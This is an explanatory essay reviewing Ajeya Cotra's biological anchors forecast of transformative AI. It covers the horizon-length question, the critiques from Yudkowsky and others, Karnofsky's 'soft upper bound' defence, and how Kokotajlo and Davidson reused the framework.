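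Training at a one-year horizon would also require 650 trillion subjective years of experience, because the formula calls for 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. The AI Futures Project points out that even a billion examples of long tasks are hard to obtain. There aren't a billion video games, and playing that many for ten hours each would take ten billion hours. Developers also can't have a model practise founding a company a billion times. If TAI did need this kind of training, they would have to rely heavily on simulation.

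### The case for short horizons

Cotra thought models trained only on short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable work, or make it much more efficient. One of her examples was answering customer service calls. A developer could train a model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally on ratings of how well it handled customers. A call usually lasts only a few minutes, and the horizon would probably be even shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English and the right reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

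Work of this kind might not be enough for transformative AI, but Cotra saw several ways developers might also train models for longer tasks without waiting for long-term results.

**Imitation and human feedback.** A model can learn to copy what experts do at each step, even if the experts' decisions take years to pay off. People can also reward actions that they expect to work out well. Cotra compared this with small children, who do their homework or brush their teeth for an adult's immediate approval and benefit much later. The method would need especially little human feedback if predicting human approval takes a much smaller model than earning it. Developers could then use the feedback to train the small model, and use its predictions to train the large one.

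**Composing short reasoning steps.** People often make long-term decisions through a chain of short arguments. Someone with no good ideas for finding more customers might conclude that their company is worth less than a buyer has offered, and so decide to sell. A model could learn the individual steps, combine many of them to reach a decision, and then learn to produce that decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same basic idea to learn board games, imitating the results of its own slower search through possible moves.

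**Generalising from short tasks to long ones.** Cotra thought a large enough model trained on arithmetic with increasingly long numbers would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and could then handle numbers far longer than any in its training. Other skills might generalise in the same way. For example, people can plan for periods longer than a generation, although their evolution did not involve direct training on such long periods.

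**Learning little from the long tasks.** Some long-term behaviour may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Cotra imagined a simulated body that is hard to control but earns a reward if it keeps moving left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move takes a great deal of data with a horizon of one step. Learning to go left takes very little data with a horizon of 10,000. If N data points teach movement and M teach direction, the average horizon is:

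(N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

With one data point about direction for every 10,000 about movement, the average horizon is only about two steps. Cotra thought OpenAI's Dota 2 system might be a real example of this. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system became very strong with a horizon of about two steps because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre long-term strategy.

She also noted that some valuable work comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist might spend a few hours or days learning about a company before deciding whether to invest. The result may take years to appear, but the model wouldn't have to keep running during that time, and running only the environment would probably take much less compute.

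Developers could combine these approaches. They might start with tasks that take hours or days, train mostly on five-minute versions, and use human feedback for whatever didn't transfer to the full-length tasks. People could then do the parts that the model still did badly.

Cotra expected that shortening horizons would require years of accumulated know-how, so she thought it more plausible that developers could bring them down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would raise the probability of short horizons over time, but her forecast keeps it fixed. By 2022 she had shifted her own view towards shorter horizons.

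### Averaging over a mixture of horizons

Training for TAI would probably involve many horizons at once. A StarCraft player needs moment-to-moment reflexes and a strategy for the whole game. A model that writes fiction has to get the grammar right in every sentence and keep characters consistent across a novel. The formula uses a single average horizon length, and Cotra had heard three views about how to find it.

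On one view, nearly all the training goes into predicting what comes next, for example in text. This teaches the model useful concepts, so it needs very little extra training for longer tasks, and the average horizon stays short.

On another view, a significant share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must come from long tasks such as learning a complex skill over months. Even 1% would dominate the average. If one data point in 100 lasts 10⁹ seconds, the average is at least 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, however short the others are.

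The third view is that training needs fewer data points at each longer horizon, because skills partly carry over from shorter tasks. Cotra modelled this with a single number, q. A fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, one second. A fraction q of what remains has a horizon of ten seconds, a fraction q of what then remains has a horizon of 100 seconds, and so on. Whatever is left at the end has a horizon of 10⁹ seconds. The average is:

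H = Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ × 10ⁿ + (1 − q)⁹ × 10⁹ seconds, summing from n = 0 to 8

Cotra gave the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows use the same formula.

| q | Share of data at the longest horizon | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the average horizon by about five orders of magnitude, and the compute requirement falls by the same factor. At the growth rates in Cotra's forecast, this moves the predicted arrival of transformative AI at least 13 years earlier. Nobody had measured q, and a wide range of values seems reasonable.

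The average is so sensitive because the longest data points supply most of the total experience. With q at 0.2, they supply 97% of it. With q at 0.8, only one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these still supply more than half. A developer who managed without them would cut the average from 15 minutes to about seven.

Cotra began her research favouring the view that long tasks would dominate. By the end she was very unsure which view was right, and she thought different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement over timelines among people she had talked to.

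### Attempts to test the idea

Cotra told Filan in 2021 that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly, and that such research would be the most useful kind of scaling study for her forecast. She suggested testing it with a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which good players might take an hour to solve a level and get no score until they succeed. If training a model to play such a game took much less compute than an hour-long horizon implied, she would give much more weight to short horizons.

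In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested whether the amount of data needed rises in proportion to the horizon. They trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward for each correct label. They altered the training algorithm so that it also gave earlier labels credit for each reward, although those labels had not affected the reward. They varied the length of this artificial horizon, h, from 1 to 256 steps.

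The misplaced credit adds noise to the signal that tells the algorithm how to adjust the network. Hilton and his colleagues showed mathematically that the noise has a fixed part, which comes from the task itself, and a part that grows roughly in proportion to h. More noise requires proportionally more data, so they predicted:

data needed = a + b × h

The amount of data networks needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this pattern closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, networks needed less data as h rose. The researchers suspected that poorly chosen training settings caused this.

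Cotra's formula has no equivalent of the fixed term, a. If a were 1,000 times b, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 1,000 would only double the data needed, whereas her formula would multiply it by 1,000. For long enough horizons, the fixed term becomes negligible and the two formulas agree. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether any realistic tasks have horizons that long.

Their experiment was also much simpler than most training. Each digit was independent of the one before, so the network never had to explore or carry out a plan. They found much larger differences between tasks. For a network of the same size, Dota 2 required about 2,000 times as much training as the digits. Horizon length could plausibly explain part of this, but the games differ from digit labelling in many other ways.

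Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reviewed the evidence and tentatively concluded that horizon length couldn't give useful estimates of TAI's compute requirement in practice. If horizon length is the time until feedback arrives, running a company might have a horizon eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole on one's hand. But developers can train a model on easier or related tasks first, and someone learning to run a company gets a lot of useful feedback long before the company succeeds or fails. Compute estimates based on the whole task's horizon would therefore tend to be too high.

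The researcher suggested estimating the horizon separately for each phase of training. A language model first learns to predict text, with a horizon of one word, and later learns from human judgments of longer answers. This approach might work for known methods, but nobody knows how to divide a task like running a company into shorter ones, or how much each part matters. Measuring the horizon by experiment is also difficult, since even leading laboratories had made mistakes in measuring how data requirements grow with model size.

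In a discussion below the post, Epoch's researcher still saw a use for Cotra's approach of spreading probability over a broad range of horizons, but doubted that anyone could narrow the range enough to be worth the effort. The researcher leaned towards shorter horizons because developers had already found ways to turn many long tasks into short learning problems.

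## The case that the report restates its author's judgments

Cotra set the anchor weights from her own priors, and nobody has found a good way to measure horizon length. Some critics conclude that the date near 2050 was simply her opinion, and that an elaborate calculation made it seem more authoritative than it was. They argue that brains are no guide to AI, that the result depends on one or two trends she had hardly studied, or that she was drawn to a reasonable-sounding date and chose inputs to match.

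If this criticism is right, the calculation might add nothing to Cotra's opinions, or only its median might be untrustworthy. In the second case, readers could still use the model to see what someone would have to believe to expect TAI by a given year.

### Whether biological computation is a guide to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for us to infer the needs of one from the other. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the essay as an imagined conversation with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. Nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers could draw 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses, and he thought that counting operations was no better.

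Yudkowsky also tested the model against past progress. If algorithms improve as steadily as Cotra assumed, researchers using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players a decade later, with 8 to 16 times as much compute as it used. In 2006 researchers had only just found a way to train networks with more than a few layers. Yudkowsky thought it absurd that so little extra hardware could have replaced everything they learned afterwards. Scott Alexander, who quotes this exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, summarised the objection as a claim that Cotra had allowed for normal algorithmic progress but not paradigm shifts.

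Readers of Yudkowsky's essay tested the point on chess. Paul Christiano reported a comparison between Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, and a modern program. A team could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute if it had modern algorithms, or while spending over 1,000 times less on compute if it had modern hardware. But no realistic amount of hardware would bring the old program up to modern strength.

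This is a problem for the central quantity in Cotra's model, the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Mark Xu suggested in the same discussion that each algorithm benefits from extra compute only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. If 2020 algorithms stop benefiting well short of TAI, the requirement could be astronomically large, even if a later algorithm would need little compute to reach TAI. When Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, Vanessa Kosoy replied that she had asked what the quantity means, not how large it is.

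Cotra's 10% for "none of these" partly allows for this, but she treats the failure of 2020 methods as a reason to expect TAI later. Yudkowsky instead expected researchers to find something better long before anyone could afford to scale up the old methods. The date would then depend on when they found it, which Cotra's model doesn't predict.

Yudkowsky said he knew very little about when transformative AI would arrive. He later summarised his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if he had to name a direction, he would say her timelines were too long. He reasoned that evolution found intelligence by blind chance, while a child learns efficiently from limited experience. He expected new methods to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood, so that it would need less compute.

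Alexander pointed out that a new paradigm could also need more compute, as deep learning had. The earlier forecasters whom Yudkowsky criticised had mostly predicted AI too early, whereas he was accusing Cotra of predicting it too late. Yudkowsky's argument that her forecast was too late also relies on a comparison with biology, which he couldn't have used if such comparisons carried no information.

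In the chess result, hardware made a large and measurable difference to what a given program could do, so compute is relevant to when a capability arrives. But converting between the algorithms of different decades can fail completely, and Cotra's median depends on making that conversion over 30 years.

### Averaging estimates that may all be wrong

Jacob Cannell thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to earlier forecasters, but he agreed with his criticism of spreading probability over six anchors. Cannell described the model as "smearing probability mass" over anchors that mostly lacked a basis in engineering, and he expected most readers to look only at the median.

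A LessWrong writer developed this objection in 2026, in reply to Alexander's more favourable retrospective. People often estimate an unknown quantity by multiplying several rough guesses, which can work well because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. The writer used this method to estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States and was off by a factor of ten. The method doesn't work if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer, even if the other four are good.

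The writer accepted that averaging is useful when several methods measure the same thing with different errors. For example, a charity could estimate the effect of malaria nets from population studies and from records of net use, then average the two. Cotra's anchors are instead rival hypotheses, so averaging them helps only if whoever thought of them chose from sensible possibilities.

The writer cited the nematodes as evidence that Cotra was not doing so. These tiny worms account for most of the computation in the evolution anchor, but what happens inside an individual worm seems to have nothing to do with how people became intelligent. The writer thought this result should have made Cotra distrust the process that produced it, but she kept it in. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them would barely change the forecast. The writer compared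 this to an economist who forecasts ordinary growth but gives a 10% chance each to the return of Christ and the arrival of generous aliens. Even if the two extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast.

The nematode objection is weak against the evolution anchor as an upper bound on the compute needed, but strong against it as an estimate of the smallest sufficient amount. If rerunning evolution would produce intelligence, counting irrelevant worms makes the estimate too high but still leaves it as an upper bound. Cotra used the anchor this way when she gave a 90% chance that no more compute would be needed. She also gave 10% to the hypothesis that about this much is the smallest sufficient amount, and a count of worms is no reason to believe that. But she got that 10% by subtraction, so it didn't depend on the worms.

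The general argument about multiplying guesses also weakens an estimate of a date less than an estimate of compute. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only about eight years. Her forecast could therefore hold up despite several bad guesses, but not if compute turned out to be the wrong thing to estimate.

To estimate roughly how much the averaging itself contributed, suppose we keep only the unadjusted lifetime and evolution totals, 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, and treat every order of magnitude between them as equally likely. With the same 10% set aside for "none of these", the median requirement would be about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. At Cotra's growth rates, that much computation would become affordable in about 2043, within a decade of her own median.

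This partly supports the critics, since her careful division of probability among the anchors moved the date by less than ten years compared with a flat guess. But the flat guess takes its range from biology. Someone who thinks the lifetime and evolution totals are both irrelevant has no reason to use that range and would need another way to decide whether TAI takes 10²⁵ FLOP or 10⁶⁰.

### Dependence on continued hardware growth

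The blogger nostalgebraist objected to a different half of the model. As Astral Codex Ten describes the critique, he thought Cotra's calculation added little to its assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any method, even a simulation of evolution, and the anchors affect only how long that takes.

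As a rough check, suppose the price of compute had stopped falling in 2025, while spending grew and algorithms improved as Cotra expected, up to the limits she set. By 2100 a developer could afford about 10³⁰ FLOP. Better algorithms would have reduced the medium-horizon network's median from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is still 30 times too much. Only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, with a combined weight of 25%, would have affordable medians. Cotra's 78% chance that TAI is affordable by 2100 would probably fall well below 50%.

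Stopping either of the other trends changes the forecast less. If either spending had stayed at $1 billion or algorithms had stayed as they were in 2020, the medium-horizon network would still become affordable in the mid-2060s. Nostalgebraist was therefore right that the forecast depends more on hardware than on anything else that changes over time, at least for whether TAI arrives this century.

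Part of his complaint was that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things", though he praised her for admitting how little time she had spent on some inputs. A reader could be impressed by the work on neurons and nematodes without noticing how much the result depended on a few growth rates. He mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost in passing, but Alexander later concluded that this input had mattered most.

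The model's probabilities also don't show this dependence. Cotra gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single numbers. Readers could change these rates in her spreadsheet, but she calculated the headline probabilities as if the rates were known. Hobbhahn, whom Alexander quotes, thought this made the model overconfident.

Alexander wrote that he had never entirely understood the objection about Moore's law. The forecast also assumes that no meteor hits the Earth, and he thought a calculation could be useful even if it took such things for granted. The comparison is too generous to the forecast, because a hardware slowdown was a real possibility in 2020 and Cotra had to choose how large it would be. But his main point holds, because someone who accepts that chips will keep improving still doesn't know whether TAI is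 10 or 80 years away, and the model gives a way to work that out. Nostalgebraist shows that the median is only as reliable as a few lightly researched trends.

### A familiar date

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date itself. He cited "Platt's law", Charles Platt's remark that people always forecast strong AI about 30 years ahead. In 1988, Hans Moravec gave 2010, which was 22 years ahead. Vernor Vinge gave 2023 in a 1993 speech, 30 years ahead, and Ray Kurzweil gave the same year in 2001, 22 years ahead. Cotra's computed median of 2052 was 32 years ahead.

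The pattern is looser than this suggests. Kokotajlo found that Moravec's 1988 book forecast that personal computers would match the brain's computing power in 40 years and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. Christiano thought Moravec had expected AI's large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030. Alexander suspected that Vinge knew about Platt's law and might have been joking.

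Matthew Barnett tested the law on a larger set of forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts. A line fitted to all of them didn't match the law well. When he dropped every forecast later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* doesn't accept the comparison with past forecasts as a serious objection.

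Platt's law, the habit of predicting AI in 30 years, could have influenced Cotra's result only through her choice of inputs. With the same inputs, the model gives the same calendar year whenever someone runs it, so in 2030 its median would be only 22 years ahead.

### Whether the date shaped the inputs

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective suggested that Cotra may have done more than misjudge one input, and that the bottom line may have been "more or less already written by social pressures and vibes". In that case, if she had started with a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

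Old versions of Cotra's spreadsheet would be good evidence if they showed that she changed a weight or a growth rate after seeing a date that looked too early. A very different date from people who chose the inputs separately, without seeing the result, would also support the case. The critics offered neither, so the case rests on indirect signs.

One such sign would be a series of judgment calls that all pushed the date the same way, but Cotra's seem to have pushed it in both directions. She slowed algorithmic progress below the measured rate, assumed that a model would need ten times the brain's computation, and lowered the probability that training would take little computation, all of which made the date later. But she also made it earlier by assuming that the price of computation would fall faster than it had in the previous decade, skewing the evolution anchor towards lower values,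 and giving only 15% to the long-horizon network that she considered the default. The choices that delayed the date may have had more effect.

Alexander replied to the commenter that Cotra had little freedom to choose. He said that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and that even if she had adjusted its rate in the other direction, her forecast would still have been far too late. He was slightly wrong about the study, because Cotra's report mentions another, from 2013, which covered six areas of computing. She decided not to examine it in detail and relied on Christiano's summary that the compute needed had halved every 13 to 36 months. That rate was similar to the newer study's or somewhat slower, so giving it more weight wouldn't have produced an earlier date.

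The commenter answered that Cotra had plenty of other inputs to adjust, as her later revision showed. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She now thought that automating AI research might be enough for transformative AI, which made short horizons more plausible. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up language models would be enough, and she expected growing investment to speed up research. She also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed. None of the main changes was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

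Cotra attributed the revision mostly to further thought and conversation, rather than to events. The commenter found it suspicious that she had moved in the same direction as opinion around her. But people can change their opinions for good reasons, and at least the correction to the price of compute was factual. The revision shows that a reasonable person could have used the same framework in 2020 to get an earlier date, but it doesn't explain why Cotra didn't get one.

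In 2022 she wrote that she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because a large change would make people think less of her earlier judgment, while holding out some hope for her original view might protect her reputation. She also described pressure in the other direction, since most of her social circle expected AI soon and for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short.

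These remarks give a reason to expect her later revisions to be too small, but they are about revising a published forecast, so they can't explain how she first arrived at 2050. In January 2026 she published new predictions for the year, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative by early March. Slow updating could explain this, but so could AI progress that surprised nearly everyone.

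### Pressure from Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025) extended the accusation to Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted that December. He described the staff as very earnest people whose estimates had ended up absurd and "ultimately self-serving". He thought it was hard to form beliefs about timelines without being influenced by what funders and friends like to hear, and that Open Philanthropy hadn't treated this as a hard problem. He blamed the organisation more than Cotra, and asked insiders to correct him if he was wrong.

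Several people replied that the friends in question had expected AI sooner than Cotra did. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord asked staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their forecasts of human-level AI. Their eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected AI in 10 to 20 years. If Cotra had wanted to please the people around her, she would probably have chosen an earlier date.

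The pressure might have come from a wider audience. Alexander noted in 2022 that Cotra's date was close to those of surveyed AI experts and the forecasting site Metaculus, so it was a safe answer. One person recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so publicly. They feared that doing so would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. This single recollection doesn't mention Cotra's report, but it shows how published dates could have been later than private ones.

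Other evidence in the thread counts against the idea that Cotra simply wanted to sound conventional, because Cotra published a spending forecast far above what careful outsiders believed. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant pointed out that Cotra's report had publicly predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, predicted that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million.

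The thread also shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why the method's users don't admit that the intuition comes first, if the method can give 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but said that working with this model had changed his own.

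Their exchange shows that the framework can't determine a date by itself, but the framework still limits which beliefs are consistent with each other. At Cotra's growth rates, developers in 2030 could afford only the equivalent of a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 100 times less than the short-horizon network's median requirement. Someone who expects TAI by then has to believe that the requirement is much smaller or that growth will be much faster, and people can measure growth.

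## The case that the calculation adds information

Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report, but the report influenced his view of AI timelines more than any other argument he could assess himself. He doubted anyone would create TAI through the single enormous training run that Cotra pictured. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, bring in money and data, and gradually become broader until some combination of them could automate much of science. He also thought compute probably wasn't the only major obstacle.

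His defence is that the calculation limits which probabilities a person can reasonably hold, even if it can't identify the most likely year. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature and predict a particular value. Cotra's model leaves out influences on AI that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, gives ranges instead:

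| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Lowest he could understand | Highest he could understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% | 90% |

According to Cotra's projections, developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed, and would have had 80 years, longer than programmable computers had existed by 2020. Karnofsky thought too many uncertain things would have to go right for transformative AI to arrive by 2036. For example, if training needed long horizons, there would almost certainly be too little compute by then.

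These ranges are wide, but they exclude the common opinion that TAI is nowhere close and can be ignored. Karnofsky was mainly addressing people who started with that opinion. He didn't think the report should change the minds of people who already expected TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biology.

### The soft upper bound

The argument for a latest date assumes that by some year a developer can afford to train TAI by brute force, a wasteful method that would work. If someone has found a cheaper method by then, the developer can use it, and if not, the developer can still pay for brute force. Cotra wrote that somebody might plausibly develop TAI through "that route or any cheaper route". A new approach could therefore bring the date forward, but a failure to find one wouldn't push it back. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* uses this argument against Yudkowsky's complaint that the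 report depends on deep learning remaining the best method.

If the argument holds, TAI by a given year is at least as likely as the big training run being affordable by then. Cotra's 47% for 2050 would be a minimum, and her computed median of 2052 would be the latest reasonable median.

The bound is "soft" because the argument depends on several assumptions. The brute-force method has to work, using no more compute than Cotra estimated. Compute has to become affordable at the rate she projected, and someone has to choose to spend the money. Training data, simulated environments and skilled staff also have to be available in time. Cotra thought this last assumption was weakest in the short term, because developers would have had only a few years to assemble datasets, test their systems and satisfy regulators.

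The median also depends on two probabilities that don't come from Cotra's model. The first is the chance that everything else is ready once the compute is affordable. If that is 80%, the minimum for 2050 falls from 47% to about 38%. The second is the chance that a cheaper method succeeds in the cases where the big run doesn't. If that is 20%, the total goes back up to 50%.

Cotra acknowledged that her probabilities should be too low if her analysis of the big training run was right, but wrote that other simplifications probably made them too high. She treated them as a rough central estimate, and admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". Some of her technical advisors still thought the probabilities were too low. Karnofsky made a similar adjustment. He would have been "mildly surprised" if TAI hadn't arrived by 2060, which he would normally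 translate into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

The soft upper bound therefore supports a latest date for TAI, and the median depends on a further judgment about how much earlier to set it. The bound gives no reason to rule out an early date, because a method that needs less compute could appear at any time. Karnofsky's limit of 50% for 2036 rests mostly on the lack of strong arguments for short timelines and on the same burden of proof. A commenter on his reply to Yudkowsky pointed out that the burden is reversed for practical decisions, since people who plan for a late arrival will be unprepared if TAI comes early. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acted as though TAI was 10 to 15 years away.

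Yudkowsky disputed the assumption that brute force would work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a human brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a design not too different from GPT-3's was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He called the assumption "tentative and probably true", after Yudkowsky had called it tentative and probably false. Later progress has favoured Karnofsky. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten notes that the relationship between compute and performance had mostly held.

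### If "none of these" deserves more weight

Cotra's 10% weight on "none of these" covers the possibility that brute force fails, and she chose it by judgment, like the other weights. A critic could say this makes the bound as subjective as the median. In the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one reader argued that a shortage of suitable training data could matter far more than compute. Another answered that the 10% already allowed for this, and that anyone who disagreed could change it to 25% in the spreadsheet.

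A simple way to estimate the effect is to raise this weight and shrink the other six in proportion. The results are approximate because the method leaves out Cotra's reduction of the share over time.

| Weight on "none of these" | TAI affordable by 2050 | TAI affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Cotra) | 47% | 78% |
| 25% | 39% | 65% |
| 50% | 26% | 43% |
| 75% | 13% | 22% |

Karnofsky's lower limits, 25% by 2060 and 33% by 2100, are less sensitive to the weight than the median is. They hold until the weight reaches roughly a half. Jennifer Lin thought it about 50% likely that the brain depends on some special design. With her weight, the forecast would still be within Karnofsky's range, but the curve never reaches 50% this century, so there is no median to report.

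Someone who gives "none of these" a 75% weight falls outside Karnofsky's range, and the calculation doesn't show that they are wrong. The bound is only as strong as Cotra's separate arguments for a low weight on that option. The calculation adds the conditional claim that anyone who thinks brute force on this scale would probably work can't also dismiss TAI this century.

### From FLOP totals to years

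It's hard to guess a date from Cotra's weights, because they apply to amounts of computation. This counts against a stronger version of the criticism, that the weights already contained her answer. The middle of her combined distribution is about 10³⁵ FLOP. Karnofsky estimated that training on roughly this scale would cost about a million trillion dollars at the prices of the time, far more than all the wealth in the world. Someone who accepted the weights and saw only this price might reasonably conclude that TAI was centuries away, but at Cotra's growth rates, a developer could afford the training in the late 2040s.

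Scott Alexander tried the calculation with his own beliefs in the 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten. He found the lifetime anchor more convincing than Cotra did and the genome anchor less so. He gave the genome anchor nothing and the other five 20% each, which left nothing for "none of these". He also changed four of the assumptions about growth:

| Input | Cotra | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
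| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Cap on spending, as a share of GDP | 1% | 0.1% |
| Economic growth | 3% a year | 2% a year |

Faster algorithms and a heavier lifetime anchor should make the date earlier, while slower price falls, a lower cap and twice the weight on evolution should make it later. It would be very hard to tell without a calculation which effect would be larger. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and Alexander said that all his changes "don't really do much".

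One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought the report made a great many assumptions and reached a conclusion weaker than those assumptions. He had already changed his mind about timelines because of GPT-3, and he found no new evidence in Cotra's work.

He was right that the calculation isn't a new observation. But people often don't know what their beliefs imply, and working it out can show them that two of those beliefs conflict. Alexander needed the calculation to get 2065 from his inputs, though he learned only what those inputs implied. By 2026 he described the serious estimates as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so his changes had moved Cotra's date further from what informed people later expected.

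### Reuse by Kokotajlo and Davidson

When Cotra released the draft, she wrote that she had so far put most of her effort into the framework's high-level structure. She published a notebook for adjusting the details of each anchor and a spreadsheet for adjusting the weights and growth rates. Other researchers could keep the structure and replace whatever they thought was wrong.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who worked on AI timelines, replaces the anchors with a thought experiment. He imagines that every computer becomes a trillion times faster in 2016, and that DeepMind then trains its successor to AlphaStar with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. He asks how likely it is that somebody would build TAI by the end of 2020, which is a concrete way of asking whether the 2020 compute requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP or less.

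He proposed five projects for this world:

- a game-playing model the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and much of the internet;
- a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, with many copies organised into a kind of bureaucracy that divides up tasks;
- a simulation of evolution, with an environment designed to reward intelligence;
- engineering software that invents designs and tests them in very detailed simulations;
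- simulated brains based on a rough scan of a real one, with a search for variations that work.

Kokotajlo thought each would probably succeed. He put the chance of TAI at 90%, and said it would have been 99% if he had ignored other people's disagreement and the possibility that he had missed something. Cotra's distribution implied about 50%.

Kokotajlo then used Cotra's model to convert this disagreement into years. Suppose someone's answer is 80% instead of Cotra's 50%. If they keep the shape of her distribution below 10³⁵ FLOP, every probability in that part becomes 1.6 times as large, so the point she reached at 30% is now reached at 48%. Her curve reached that point shortly after 2040, so the new median is about 2040, roughly ten years earlier than hers. Kokotajlo considered this a conservative estimate of how much the disagreement mattered.

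Readers could argue about the projects directly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the brain simulation project. He calculated that the same method would cost about $3 for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and asked why nobody had made it work. Kokotajlo replied that this was the least likely of his five projects, though he still gave it more than even odds, and that he thought worms were harder to simulate per neuron than people. They didn't settle the question, but it was one that an experiment could test.

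*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 LessWrong post, argues that Kokotajlo's work is a reason to give Cotra less credit, because his main improvement was to throw out the anchors. It says that estimating the compute required was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it badly wrong, and it questions what she contributed. In the thread that Yudkowsky started in 2025, one participant told Kokotajlo that his models were obviously not built on Cotra's. Kokotajlo maintained that they were.

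Kokotajlo's account of how he wrote the post supports his view. He had read Cotra's report several times and started documents listing his disagreements with it. He found that some of them hardly affected the date, while the compute requirement affected it more than anything else, so he dropped the others and wrote about that. He learned from the calculation which of his opinions mattered, which he could not have done if it were only a format for presenting them. He also mostly deferred to Cotra on how quickly compute would become affordable, although he thought spending might reach a trillion dollars much sooner than she did.

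He rejected Cotra's weights but still used some of her biological quantities as reference points. He sized his game-playing model to match the human brain, and he started his simulation of evolution from her 10⁴¹ FLOP and looked for ways to reduce that by a factor of a million.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed a different part of the framework. Cotra assumed that algorithms, prices and spending would follow their usual trends until TAI arrived. Davidson's model, published in 2023, added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development before then. Astral Codex Ten reports that this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

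The framework helped Davidson find a missing cause and estimate its size. One participant in Yudkowsky's thread thought its omission was the main reason Cotra's dates were too late. But Davidson, like Cotra, used growth rates that turned out to be too slow. Researchers who share a framework can share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

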